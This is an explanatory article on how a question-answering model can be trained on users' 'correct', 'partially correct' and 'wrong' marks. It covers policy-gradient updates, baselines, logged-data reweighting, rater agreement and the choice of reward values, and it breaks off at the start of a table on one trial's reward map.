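# Learning from three-level user feedback (correct, partially correct, wrong) and how to set the rewards

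## Background: how a user's verdict becomes a training update

Three-level feedback is a user's mark of "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong" on one answer from a question-answering system. Developers can improve a released system by training it on these marks, without paying experts to write correct answers. In a trial reported in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a crowdworker acting as a user asked, "Where does the name St Albans come from?" The system was given a Wikipedia paragraph that opens "St Albans takes its name from the first British saint, Alban", and it returned one word from it, "Alban". The user marked this answer partially correct.

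The user gave no reason, but may have found the bare name incomplete without mention of the saint. Training software needs a number and cannot use a reason or a label, so someone has to assign a number to each of the three labels beforehand. The table of these numbers is the reward map. Depending on the numbers chosen, the same click can make the model more or less likely to answer "Alban" to a similar question.

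There is little research on this exact three-level signal. Only one group has tested it with people over many rounds of use, and most of the related evidence comes from binary signals, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, or from star ratings. The process of using a number to update a model is much the same in all these cases.

### Why one mark on one answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known way of training language models on human judgement, usually starts with a paid annotator reading two answers to the same question and picking the better one. Gao and colleagues argue that this suits annotators better than users. A user who came for an answer would have to read and compare two, whereas choosing among three buttons adds little work. Answers are also easy to check in their task, extractive question answering. The system selects a stretch of text from a given paragraph,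 or indicates that the paragraph contains no answer, and the user can see the selected words highlighted in place.

A comparison ranks two answers without establishing whether either is right, so one ranks higher even when both are wrong. A single mark records how correct the user judged one answer to be, but it is coarse and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, sometimes noisy.

Deployed systems use other feedback alongside single marks, but the single mark is the one that fits into ordinary use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. It also lists side-by-side preferences among the measures OpenAI collects when it tries a new model on a small number of users.

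### The learning problem

Three terms describe the situation. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability; the usual notation is π(answer | question), the probability of that answer given that question. A reward is the number that the training software attaches to an answer once the user has marked it. A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which the system sees a question, gives one answer, and learns the reward of that answer only. (The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine: a gambler who pulls one lever finds out nothing about the others. The "context" is whatever the system sees before it acts, here the question and its paragraph.)

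Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022) explain in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* how this differs from ordinary supervised training. A supervised dataset pairs each question with its right answer, regardless of what the model does. Bandit data pair each question with the answer the model gave and the reward that followed, so a different model would have produced different data. If the system never offers a particular answer, no user marks it, and the log holds no direct evidence of whether it was any good.

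The bandit formulation also treats every exchange as self-contained, so an answer affects only its own reward. Real users rephrase a question after a bad answer, or give up. Ignoring this keeps the mathematics simple and is probably a fair approximation for single factual questions, but it is a worse one for long conversations.

### The basic update

The learner's aim is to raise the average reward. The standard way of doing so is the policy gradient, which changes the model's parameters in proportion to

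r × ∇log π(answer | question)

where r is the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the product as two separate pieces. The gradient term, ∇log π, is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this answer becomes more likely. The reward says how far to go, and its sign says whether to go forwards or backwards. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero leaves the model where it was.

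The formula follows from the aim of increasing expected reward. The expected reward on a question is the sum, over all possible answers, of π(answer) × r(answer). Its gradient is the sum of r × ∇π. Since ∇π equals π × ∇log π, the gradient is the average of r × ∇log π over answers drawn from the policy. One marked answer therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the direction that improves the policy, provided the system sampled that answer from its own probabilities.

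For example, another user in the trial asked what Saladin died from, and the paragraph stated that he died of a fever on 4 March 1193 at Damascus. A model might assign probability 0.6 to the answer "4 March 1193", 0.3 to "a fever" and 0.1 to "Damascus". It gives each candidate a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of log π with respect to each score is one minus the candidate's probability if the user saw that answer, and minus its probability otherwise. If the user sees "4 March 1193", the gradient is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1).

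Suppose the user marks it wrong and the reward is −0.1, the value Gao and colleagues gave to a wrong stretch of text. With a step size of 1, the scores change as follows.

| Candidate | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 March 1193" (shown) | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.584 |
| "a fever" | 0.3 | +0.03 | 0.313 |
| "Damascus" | 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.102 |

The right answer gained the most only because the model already ranked it second. "Damascus", which is just as wrong as the date, gained too. If the model had ranked "Damascus" above the right answer, "Damascus" would have gained the most. The mark carries information only about what was wrong, so the update spreads the freed probability over the alternatives according to the probabilities the model already gave them.

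A positive mark is much more specific. If the user had seen "a fever" and the reward had been 1, the scores would have moved by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, with the only increase going to the known good answer. This is one reason Gao and colleagues start their 2022 simulations with a model that already has some supervised training. A random stretch of text is almost always a bad answer, and "wrong" marks alone give a model very little information about which answers are right.

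The example stores a separate score for each candidate on each question, whereas a real model computes the scores from parameters that all questions share. An update for Saladin therefore also shifts the answers to questions about other people's deaths. As a result, a few marks can improve answers to questions nobody has marked, but a bad mark can also make answers to other questions worse.

In theory, answers should be drawn at random, so that "a fever" would appear three times in ten and receive its own marks. In these experiments, Gao and colleagues instead always show the most probable answer, which is also better for users. They had tried random sampling and found it less beneficial, possibly because a paragraph contains so many stretches of text to choose from. The drawback of always showing the most probable answer is that the second candidate gets no marks until the first becomes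 less probable than it, which takes nine "wrong" marks in a row in the example above.

### Baseline and advantage

Without a baseline, a reward of 0.5 makes an answer more likely because it is above zero, even if the system usually earns 0.7 on such questions. A baseline is a reference reward that the training software subtracts from the answer's reward before making the update. The result is called the advantage. With a baseline of 0.7, an answer worth 0.5 has an advantage of −0.2, so the update makes it less likely.

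Lambert lists the average reward in the current batch, or a moving average of recent rewards, as the simplest baselines. They steady learning, because individual rewards vary and so do the updates based on them. If the system samples its answers from the policy, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged. In the Saladin example, the gradient for the first candidate's score is 0.4 when the user sees that candidate and −0.6 when the user sees either of the others. Weighted by how often each case occurs, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so multiplying the gradient by a constant baseline also gives an average of zero.

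That cancellation fails when the system always shows its top answer, because it never shows the others. A baseline then changes what the model learns, and so does adding a constant to every entry in the reward map. Gao and colleagues use no baseline, so the sign of the reward the developers assign to a label determines whether the answer gains or loses probability.

### Online and offline learning

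In online learning, the system updates the model after each mark and uses that mark only once. Each update changes the same model that gave the answer. In offline learning, the developers first collect a batch of marks on a fixed model's answers and then train on the batch, often several times.

Online learning lets later users benefit at once from earlier marks. Offline learning is easier to build and supervise because training stays separate from the running service and developers can test the new model before anyone uses it. In their trial with people, Gao and colleagues collect marks on a fixed model, then train it and release the new version for the next round. Each training batch is half recent marks and half marks from earlier rounds. Learning is offline within a round, but each new round adds marks on the current model's answers.

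Some companies have shortened this cycle to hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a code-completion tool that learns from a binary signal, whether the programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took an hour and a half to two hours. Cursor also reports releasing a new version of Composer, its coding agent, every five hours. These companies keep the cycle short because the policy-gradient formula requires answers from the policy it is improving, and after one update the logged answers come from an older policy.

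The alternative to collecting fresh data is to correct the old data with an importance weight, which is the probability the current model gives a logged answer divided by the probability the answer had when the user saw it. If "4 March 1193" had probability 0.6 then and has 0.3 now, its weight is 0.5, and its reward counts half. An answer that has become more likely gets a weight above 1. One that went from 0.1 to 0.6 would count six times, and a few such answers could dominate the training. Gao and colleagues therefore clip the weight in their simulations, reducing any value above 1 to 1.

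The weight also shrinks the updates against an answer marked wrong as that answer becomes less likely. Offline training reuses each mark many times, and without the weight, every pass would lower the answer's score by nearly the full amount, however unlikely the answer had already become. Once an answer's probability has dropped from 0.6 to 0.06, its weight is 0.1, and the next pass changes its score by about −0.009 instead of −0.094.

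The weight's statistical guarantee requires that every answer had some chance of appearing in the log and that the recorded probabilities are correct. A system that always shows its top answer fails the first condition, and reweighting the answers users saw cannot reveal how they would have marked the others.

### Several answers to one question

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead has the model produce several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose correct, partially correct and wrong answers receive rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. In a group with one correct answer, one partially correct and two wrong, the average is 0.375, so the partially correct answer has an advantage of +0.125. In a group with three correct answers and the same partially correct one, the average is 0.875, so its advantage is −0.375. The update encourages the partially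 correct answer in the first group and discourages it in the second, even though its reward is 0.5 in both.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the method from the basic policy gradient and proves some of its consequences. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the answers were all correct or all wrong. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same credit. So when a long answer contains one false sentence and gets a middling reward, the update pushes the false sentence and the true ones in the same direction.

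The original version of the method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers earn the same reward, and that some researchers leave the division out. With three-level feedback, the division also means that when only two of the three labels occur in a group, the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect the advantages. In the group with three correct answers and one partially correct, for example, the advantages after division are about +0.58 and −1.73 whether partially correct is worth 0.5 or 0.9.

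Group-relative training needs a reward for every answer in a group, so it needs another source of rewards when a user reads only one answer. One common source is a reward model, a separate model that developers train on past ratings to predict how a person would rate an answer. During training, it scores the policy's answers, including ones no user has seen. Gao and colleagues use the number for each label directly in the update, without a reward model. They left a direct comparison of the two methods to future work.

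## What users mean by correct, partially correct and wrong

A click on one of the three buttons is a measurement of how good an answer was. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats all human feedback as a measurement, and the recorded value also depends in its account on the person (what they know, how tired they are), on what the interface displays and permits, and on the state of the model. Two users can therefore click different buttons for the same answer without either being careless, and rewriting the instructions changes the data.

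### The written guidelines

Gao and colleagues had workers ask questions whose answers they did not know, then judge each reply against the paragraph beside it. "Correct" in their trial therefore means that the paragraph supports the answer, which is usually but not always the same as the answer being true.

| Label | The system selects some text | The system replies "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|
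| Correct | The text answers the question | No single stretch of the paragraph answers the question |
| Partially correct | The text answers only part of the question, or answers it but includes irrelevant material | No rule |
| Wrong | The text does not answer the question at all | Some stretch of the paragraph does answer the question |

Workers learned the rules partly from worked examples and had to get at least nine of ten test questions right before they could take part. Users of a released product would normally see only three buttons, so their marks probably follow these definitions less closely.

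The answer "Alban", to the question about St Albans, was incomplete. So was the answer to a user who asked which person was most suspected of being Jack the Ripper. The system selected "an educated upper-class man, possibly a doctor", but the source paragraph continues "or an aristocrat" and also reports a rival view that the killer had a regular job and lived locally. The user chose "partially correct". The rule would also cover answers that include irrelevant material, though none of the eight exchanges printed in the paper has this fault. An example would be answering "a fever on 4 March 1193" when asked what Saladin died from, since the date is irrelevant.

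Users also marked some "unanswerable" replies partially correct, although the guidelines don't define that label for such replies. One user asked for the names of Radha's lovers in Hindu mythology. The paragraph says she became Krishna's beloved, so "unanswerable" looks wrong under the guidelines. Another asked who originally invented or programmed the Solaris operating system. The printed part of the paragraph names the companies behind the software but no individual, so "unanswerable" looks correct. By "partially correct", both users may have meant that the paragraph held something relevant, or they may have been unsure.

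Even a plain factual answer could get any of the three labels. A sample screen from the trial shows the question "When was Wrigley Field built?" and the answer "April 23, 1914". According to the paragraph, the park was ready by that day, when the first home game was played. A lenient user could mark the answer correct, a more careful one partially correct, and a strict one wrong because it is not a construction date.

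The marks were at least stable in aggregate. In the ninth round, Gao and colleagues redeployed their original model alongside the newest one, without telling users which they were using. "Correct" made up 47.7% of the original model's marks the first time and 47.9% the second. "Partially correct" rose from 11.5% to 14.4%, a difference of about six answers in 200, which chance could easily produce. The questions were different each time, so the comparison suggests that users as a group kept the same standards, but it doesn't show that any two users would agree about the same answer.

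### One label for several faults

An incomplete answer needs more text and a padded one needs less, but if users mark both partially correct, both receive the same reward, r_P. A positive r_P makes both answers more likely on their respective questions, and a negative r_P makes both less likely. In either case, the update doesn't indicate whether the answer should have been longer or shorter. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, the updates from incomplete and padded answers also partly cancel out in their effect on its general tendency to select long or short stretches of text.

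Raters' explanations make it easier to see the range of faults a middle grade covers. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeedbackQA, a dataset of about 9,400 ratings of answers to questions on Covid-19 guidance. Crowdworkers graded each answer "bad", "could be improved", "good" or "excellent" and wrote a short explanation. One answer graded "could be improved" did answer the question, but the worker wanted better grammar and the word "yes" removed. Another with the same grade was about online risks, when the question was how to protect against them. Most people would call the first nearly correct and the second nearly wrong.

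For a later test, Li and colleagues merged "good" and "could be improved" into a single label, "partially correct". This put answers that workers had called good in the same class as answers that missed the question.

When users mark an answer partially correct, the system could ask them to choose between "something is missing" and "something should not be there". This would separate the main faults and add one click for roughly one answer in eight. Gao and colleagues did not try this.

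### Information and effort

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. A binary mark can carry at most 1 bit, a three-level mark 1.58 bits, a four-level mark 2 bits and a five-point rating 2.32 bits. A forced choice between two answers also carries at most 1 bit, but requires the user to read more.

Real marks carry less information because users don't choose the labels equally often. In the first round of the trial, the three labels had shares of about 48%, 11% and 41%, so a mark could carry at most 1.40 bits. If "partially correct" had counted as "wrong", the maximum would have been 1.00 bits. The "partially correct" button therefore added up to 0.4 bits per mark, despite its small share. On these figures, the total information would fall only if adding the button made more than a quarter of the people who leave feedback stop doing so. That estimate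 is generous, since some of the 0.4 bits is noise.

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How many bits per rating*, tried to measure the useful information in ratings from recommender systems. They proposed comparing scales by "preference bits per second", because coarse scales are quicker to use but give the system less information. In one dataset, they estimated 0.423 bits per rating on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. Most of the gain from extra options was therefore reached by six points, but the dataset had no three-point scale, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the first extra option.

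The closest evidence comparing three labels with two is a 2016 study by Holladay and colleagues on learning from human feedback. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) cites it as showing that three-point feedback needed fewer queries to people than binary feedback for the same performance. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, 39 crowdworkers rated opinions on social questions on an 11-point scale, and the aim was to predict how a wider group would respond. A trained model needed 44% fewer respondents than simple averaging when the ratings had five levels, but it had almost no advantage when they had two. Averaging loses patterns in finer ratings, so a developer who only averages them benefits less from the extra levels.

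Offering more rating options seems to add only a little time. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45.2 seconds per item for a binary choice and 52.8 for a five-point scale, with slightly higher self-agreement on the five-point scale (0.76 against 0.73). Only five annotators used each format, and they were judging pairs of responses. The difference in time between two and three buttons on a single answer is probably smaller.

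### Agreement between raters

Many researchers have assumed that people compare two things more reliably than they grade one. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this for machine translation. An earlier system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of an e-commerce site, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

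Sixteen students rated 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, one at a time, on a five-point scale. Fourteen students compared the same translations in 400 pairs, choosing the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

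| Agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.28 | no adjustment available |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters, adjusted) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Agreement between raters was low and almost identical in both formats. The pairwise raters were more consistent with themselves, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment rescales each person's ratings to a common average and spread, which removes a tendency to rate high or low. A deployed system can do this only for users who leave many ratings. If most users click only once, the result will probably be closer to the unadjusted figure.

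The students found pairwise choices slightly easier than five-point ratings, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Those giving five-point ratings had most trouble with weighing different types of error against each other and with long sentences that contained a few serious mistakes. Users have to weigh errors in the same way when they decide whether an answer is partially correct. The pairwise raters struggled when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

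Newer results conflict, and the task seems to matter more than the format. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters gave both binary marks and pairwise choices. Their agreement by Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance, was 0.38 to 0.51 for the binary marks and −0.02 to 0.23 for the pairwise choices. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), by contrast, eight participants agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them, and took about the same time for both. The pilots for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) suggest one reason for the conflict. Participants saw a reply as either reasonable or not, and when people see a quality that way, making them rank two replies that both have it adds noise. For style, the same participants found five levels confusing,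 and the researchers settled on three.

Changing the numbers on a scale can also change the ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so any score on one had an equivalent on the others, but the human average and the model average still agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The only evidence on scales with few levels comes from model judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that their scores were modestly more reliable with five points than with three, with no consistent further gain from seven.

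The merged FeedbackQA labels give the closest estimate of how well people agree on "correct", "partially correct" and "wrong". Two crowdworkers labelled each of 60 answers, and the correlation between their labels was 0.31. Their labels matched the original rating 69% of the time. When other workers also saw the original rater's written explanation, the correlation rose to 0.80 and the match to 88%. The explanations may have pointed out faults that the workers would otherwise have missed. But many of them open with a verdict, such as that the answer does not address the question, and the workers may just have followed it. The correlation of 0.31 is more relevant to a deployed system, because its users don't see such explanations.

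### Whether to have a middle label

One argument against a middle label is that raters may apply it inconsistently. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human and model judges who decided whether a passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an answer, and they disagreed mainly about partial support. Any three-level scale will produce some of this disagreement, because raters can confuse the middle label with either of the others. Even so, "partially correct" is likely to be the least reliable of the three marks.

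*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) deliberately omits a middle score. The system uses a small language model instead of feedback buttons. The model reads what the user says after each attempt and scores the reaction 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part missed what the user asked for), 0 (wrong) or "unclear". "Ok, that works" scores 80, and "I said size 9" scores 20. Scores of 100 and 80 count as a yes, and 20 and 0 as a no. Silence, "hmm" and "I guess that'll do" are unclear, and the system learns nothing from them. If a score of 50 were available, the model could give it to every doubtful reaction, and the training software would then have to round it to a yes or a no.

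This approach discards a lot of feedback. One version of the reader gave a verdict on only 30% of the reactions in a held-out test. Its stricter replacement recognised 59% of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70%, and left the system with about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty from a judge with access to the true outcomes.

Developers can also use the third button for something other than partially correct answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians label answers correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lack the expertise to judge. Incomplete and vague answers count as incorrect. This rule makes sense for medical answers, where an omission can do harm, but it would treat "Alban" the same as an answer naming the wrong saint.

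The argument for a middle label is that it lets a single user mark a half-right answer accurately. If an answer deserves 0.5 but users can only give it 1 or 0, every mark is off by 0.5. If users split evenly, the average of 25 marks will typically be within 0.1 of the right value, but in a deployed system most questions get only one mark. Users may also not split evenly. If 80% of them are lenient and give it 1, the average will approach 0.8 however many marks are collected.

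This argument applies only if the user has a clear opinion, but Kongsilp objects to inventing a middling score for a user whose opinion is unclear. The user who marked "Alban" partially correct probably did think it was half right. The users who gave the same mark to "unanswerable" may not have known what to think, and they had no way to say so in the trial. A separate "can't tell" button, like the physicians' option to abstain, would keep doubt out of the middle label. For "unanswerable" replies, there is a good case for removing the middle button, since under the guidelines that judgement is yes or no.

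Collecting three labels also gives developers more choice in how they use the feedback. They can later count "partially correct" as wrong, or give it a reward of zero so that the model learns nothing from it, but they cannot recover a middle label from binary marks. The merged data would not quite match what two buttons would have produced, because some users who click the middle button would have chosen "correct" or "wrong" if those were the only options. Measuring that difference would require randomly assigning users to two or three buttons, and Gao and colleagues did not run a two-button version.

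## Turning three labels into numbers

A reward map has three numbers, r_C, r_P and r_W, but the developer has fewer than three real choices. If every answer the model could give has a label, only one feature of the map affects which policy is best. Deployed systems usually have a label for only one answer per question, in which case a second feature also matters.

### The middle value

Suppose that every possible answer y to a question has a label and therefore a reward r(y). The expected reward of a policy π is

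V(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y)

Now multiply every reward by a positive number a and add a constant b. The expected reward becomes

Σ π(y) × (a × r(y) + b) = a × V(π) + b

because the probabilities add up to one. The policy with the highest expected reward before the change still has the highest afterwards. The constant can even differ between questions, as long as it is the same for every answer to one question.

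A developer can therefore subtract r_W from all three rewards and divide by r_C − r_W, provided that a correct answer is worth more than a wrong one. "Wrong" becomes 0, "correct" becomes 1, and "partially correct" becomes

m = (r_P − r_W) / (r_C − r_W)

In the order correct, partially correct, wrong, the reward maps (1, 0.5, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (10, 0, −10) all put the partially correct reward halfway between the other two. They have the same middle value, m = 0.5, so they favour the same policy. Under each map, an answer sure to be partially correct is worth as much as one with a 50% chance of being correct and a 50% chance of being wrong.

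Multiplying the rewards also multiplies the size of each update. A developer can undo this by changing the step size, unless the training objective contains another term. In their 2023 trial, Gao and colleagues added an entropy term, which discourages the model from becoming too certain about whether questions are answerable. Doubling every reward would have halved that term's weight relative to the feedback.

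Group-relative training has the same property if it divides by the standard deviation. When every reward changes from r to a × r + b, the group average changes in the same way, so each answer's distance from the average is multiplied by a. The standard deviation is also multiplied by a, so the division cancels a. The table shows the advantages in a group with one correct answer, one partially correct answer and two wrong ones.

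| Reward map | m | Correct | Partially correct | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.545 | +1.47 | +0.38 | −0.92 |

Without the division, which Mishra and colleagues leave out of their derivation, the constant still cancels but the multiplier does not.

Adding the same constant to all three rewards has no effect on group-relative training, because the constant cancels when the group average is subtracted. A developer who wants correct answers to count for more than wrong ones has to change the baseline. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes this for binary rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline equal to the group average plus an offset δ. If a share p of the answers is right and a share q is wrong, the right answers get a total weight of p × (q − δ) and the wrong ones q × (p + δ).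 These weights are equal when δ = 0, but when half the answers are right and δ = −0.1, they are 0.30 and 0.20. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes lowering the baseline as the key idea of an existing method, asymmetric REINFORCE.

### The zero point

If each question has only one marked answer, there is no group of rewards to average as a baseline. Unless the training software uses another baseline, the sign of the reward determines whether training raises or lowers the answer's probability.

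In the earlier example about Saladin's death, the model gave "4 March 1193" a probability of 0.6 and the user marked it wrong. The three maps below differ only by a constant, so they have the same middle value.

| Reward map | m | Reward for "wrong" | Probability of the wrong answer after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.545 | +0.1 | 0.615 |
| 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1, 0.5, −0.1 | 0.545 | −0.1 | 0.584 |

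The first map reinforces the wrong answer, the second ignores it and the third suppresses it. The derivation above doesn't apply here because it sums over every possible answer, and the log contains only one. Adding a constant b to the rewards now adds b × π(logged answer) to the objective. A positive b therefore rewards the new model for repeating whatever answer the old model gave, and a negative b penalizes it for doing so.

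The position of zero can be measured on the same scale as the middle value:

z = (0 − r_W) / (r_C − r_W)

For the map (1, 0.5, −0.1), z is about 0.09. A partially correct answer gains probability if m is greater than z and loses it if m is smaller. If the two are equal, the mark has no effect. If z is negative, even wrong answers gain probability. Together with the overall scale, m and z determine all three rewards.

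Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that if every logged reward is positive, the training objective is highest when the model gives every logged answer a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Answers to different questions don't compete for probability, so the objective doesn't discourage the model from repeating a poor answer. The result holds whether the old system sampled its answers or always showed its top one. A real model is somewhat protected because it shares parameters across questions and training stops before it reaches this extreme.

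Importance weights help only partly. If they are exact, a constant baseline also cancels on average for logged data, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) relies on this result. The result doesn't hold for Gao and colleagues, because they always show the top answer and clip the weights. Even where it holds, a finite log can differ greatly from the average.

Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) studied this problem with finite logs in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*. They point out that shifting the rewards can make the choice of policy depend mostly on which answers the old system happened to give, rather than on which answers were good. They therefore treat the shift as a setting that developers should tune.

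They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A deliberately mediocre program guessed each picture's category and was wrong about 49% of the time. The log recorded only whether each guess was right. They then trained an image classifier on the log. Their paper uses losses, but expressed as rewards, a right guess has a reward of λ and a wrong one λ − 1, where λ is the shift. On the scale above, z is 1 − λ.

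With λ = 0, a right guess received a reward of 0 and a wrong one received −1. The resulting classifier was worse than the program that had produced the log. Values of λ from 0.8 to 1.0 worked well, and performance was worse outside that range. With a well-chosen λ, the error rate was between 8.2% and 13%, depending on the size of the log. The good range corresponds to z between 0 and 0.2, which includes the rewards of 1 and −0.1 that Gao and colleagues use for text spans. This agreement only mildly supports those values, because guessing one of ten categories is very different from selecting text.

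The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of using the current model's average reward as the baseline. Here that baseline was equivalent to a λ of about 0.1, far outside the good range.

Joachims and colleagues chose λ without knowing the right answers by using a self-normalised estimate of each trained model's average reward. They multiplied each logged reward by its importance weight, added up the results and divided by the sum of the weights. Adding a constant to every reward raises every model's estimate by that constant, so the ranking of models stays the same. Because ordinary training on small batches can't optimise this ratio directly, they trained a model for each of nine values of λ and kept the one with the best estimate.

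Lawrence and colleagues prove that a model can maximise the self-normalised estimate by giving some probability to a single answer with the top reward and none to any logged answer with a lower reward. With three-level feedback, the model could therefore abandon every partially correct answer just because the log contains a correct answer to some other question. Stopping training early, based on a separate validation set, can prevent this.

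### A constant that keeps the model close to its old answers

A positive constant is sometimes acceptable. Suppose many users ask the Saladin question, the old model samples its answers, and the log contains "4 March 1193", "a fever" and "Damascus" in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training without importance weights or negative rewards then moves the model towards each answer's logged proportion multiplied by its reward.

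| Rewards (correct, wrong) | "4 March 1193" | "a fever" (correct) | "Damascus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 2, 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Adding a larger constant to every reward keeps the new model closer to the old one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that, on logged data, lowering the baseline below zero pulls the model towards the policy that produced the log, and raising it above zero pushes the model away. Lowering the baseline is the same as adding a constant to every reward.

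Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret this pull as pessimism, a standard precaution in learning from logs. A model that moves far from its log may produce answers that nobody has rated, so there is no evidence that they are any good. They analyse training with an added KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. With the shifted baseline, they can guarantee that the trained model does about as well as any policy that the log covers well. Without the shift, their guarantee requires a log that covers every policy the model could learn.

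If a system always shows its top answer, the log covers only one answer per question, which is a reason to be pessimistic about all the others. Staying close to the log, however, means repeating the old answers, including those that users marked wrong. A zero reward for "wrong" is the natural compromise because it does not train the model to repeat the answer or to move probability to alternatives that no one has checked. A small negative reward makes some use of the "wrong" marks, with a small risk of moving probability to those unchecked alternatives.

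### Keeping negative rewards under control

Negative rewards are also dangerous on logged data without importance weights, because training can keep improving its objective indefinitely by making one wrong answer less and less likely. Repeating the update r × ∇log π maximises r × log π, and when r is negative, this rises without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

An importance weight changes the update to r × (π / μ) × ∇log π, where μ is the probability the answer had when the user saw it. Since π × ∇log π equals ∇π, the objective becomes r × π / μ. The table shows an example in which the answer had a probability of 0.6 and received a reward of −0.1.

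| Current probability | Objective without weight | Objective with weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 0.006 | 0.51 | −0.001 |
| 0.0006 | 0.74 | −0.0001 |

Without the weight, every tenfold drop in probability adds another 0.23. With it, the most that training can gain from suppressing the answer is 0.1, and nearly all of that gain comes early. (The same danger hardly arises when the system keeps collecting new marks, because users rarely see an answer that has become unlikely.)

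Le Roux and colleagues showed this failure by training Llama 3 8B, a language model, on school mathematics problems. They generated 16 solutions to each problem and gave each solution a reward of 1 or −1. Training without weights worked well at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's output no longer contained the phrase that introduces a final answer. The model kept improving when they clipped the weights for wrong solutions between 0 and 1. They also proved that the lower limit has to be zero, because the objective has no upper bound if each wrong answer keeps even a small minimum weight.

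With clipping, a correct answer that has become unlikely gets a small weight, so the model is slow to recover it. Le Roux and colleagues therefore use weights only for negative rewards and give every positive reward its full effect. This helped when correct solutions made up a small share of the training signal, but made almost no difference when their share was large.

Their results on the balance between positive and negative rewards conflict with those of Joachims and colleagues. They varied the baseline and found the best accuracy when correct solutions supplied about 10–20% of the total weight. In a dataset where half the solutions were correct, that share corresponds to a z of 0.8 to 0.9, so "wrong" should count several times as much as "correct". In the image experiment, the best z was 0.2 or less. In the first round of the 2023 trial, when nearly all the replies were text spans, positive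 rewards supplied roughly 93% of the total weight.

One likely reason for the difference is that Le Roux and colleagues had many solutions to each problem. When training made a wrong solution less likely, it could use correct solutions to the same problem to determine what should become more likely. A single "wrong" from a user doesn't indicate what the right answer would be. The low z of the image experiment is therefore probably the better guide for user feedback, although no one has made the comparison with three labels.

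### The reward map of the 2023 trial

The model in the 2023 trial first classifies the question as answerable or unanswerable from the paragraph. If it classifies the question as answerable, it then selects a span of text. The user gives the reply a single mark, which Gao and colleagues turn into a separate reward for each decision.

| Decision | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong | m | z |
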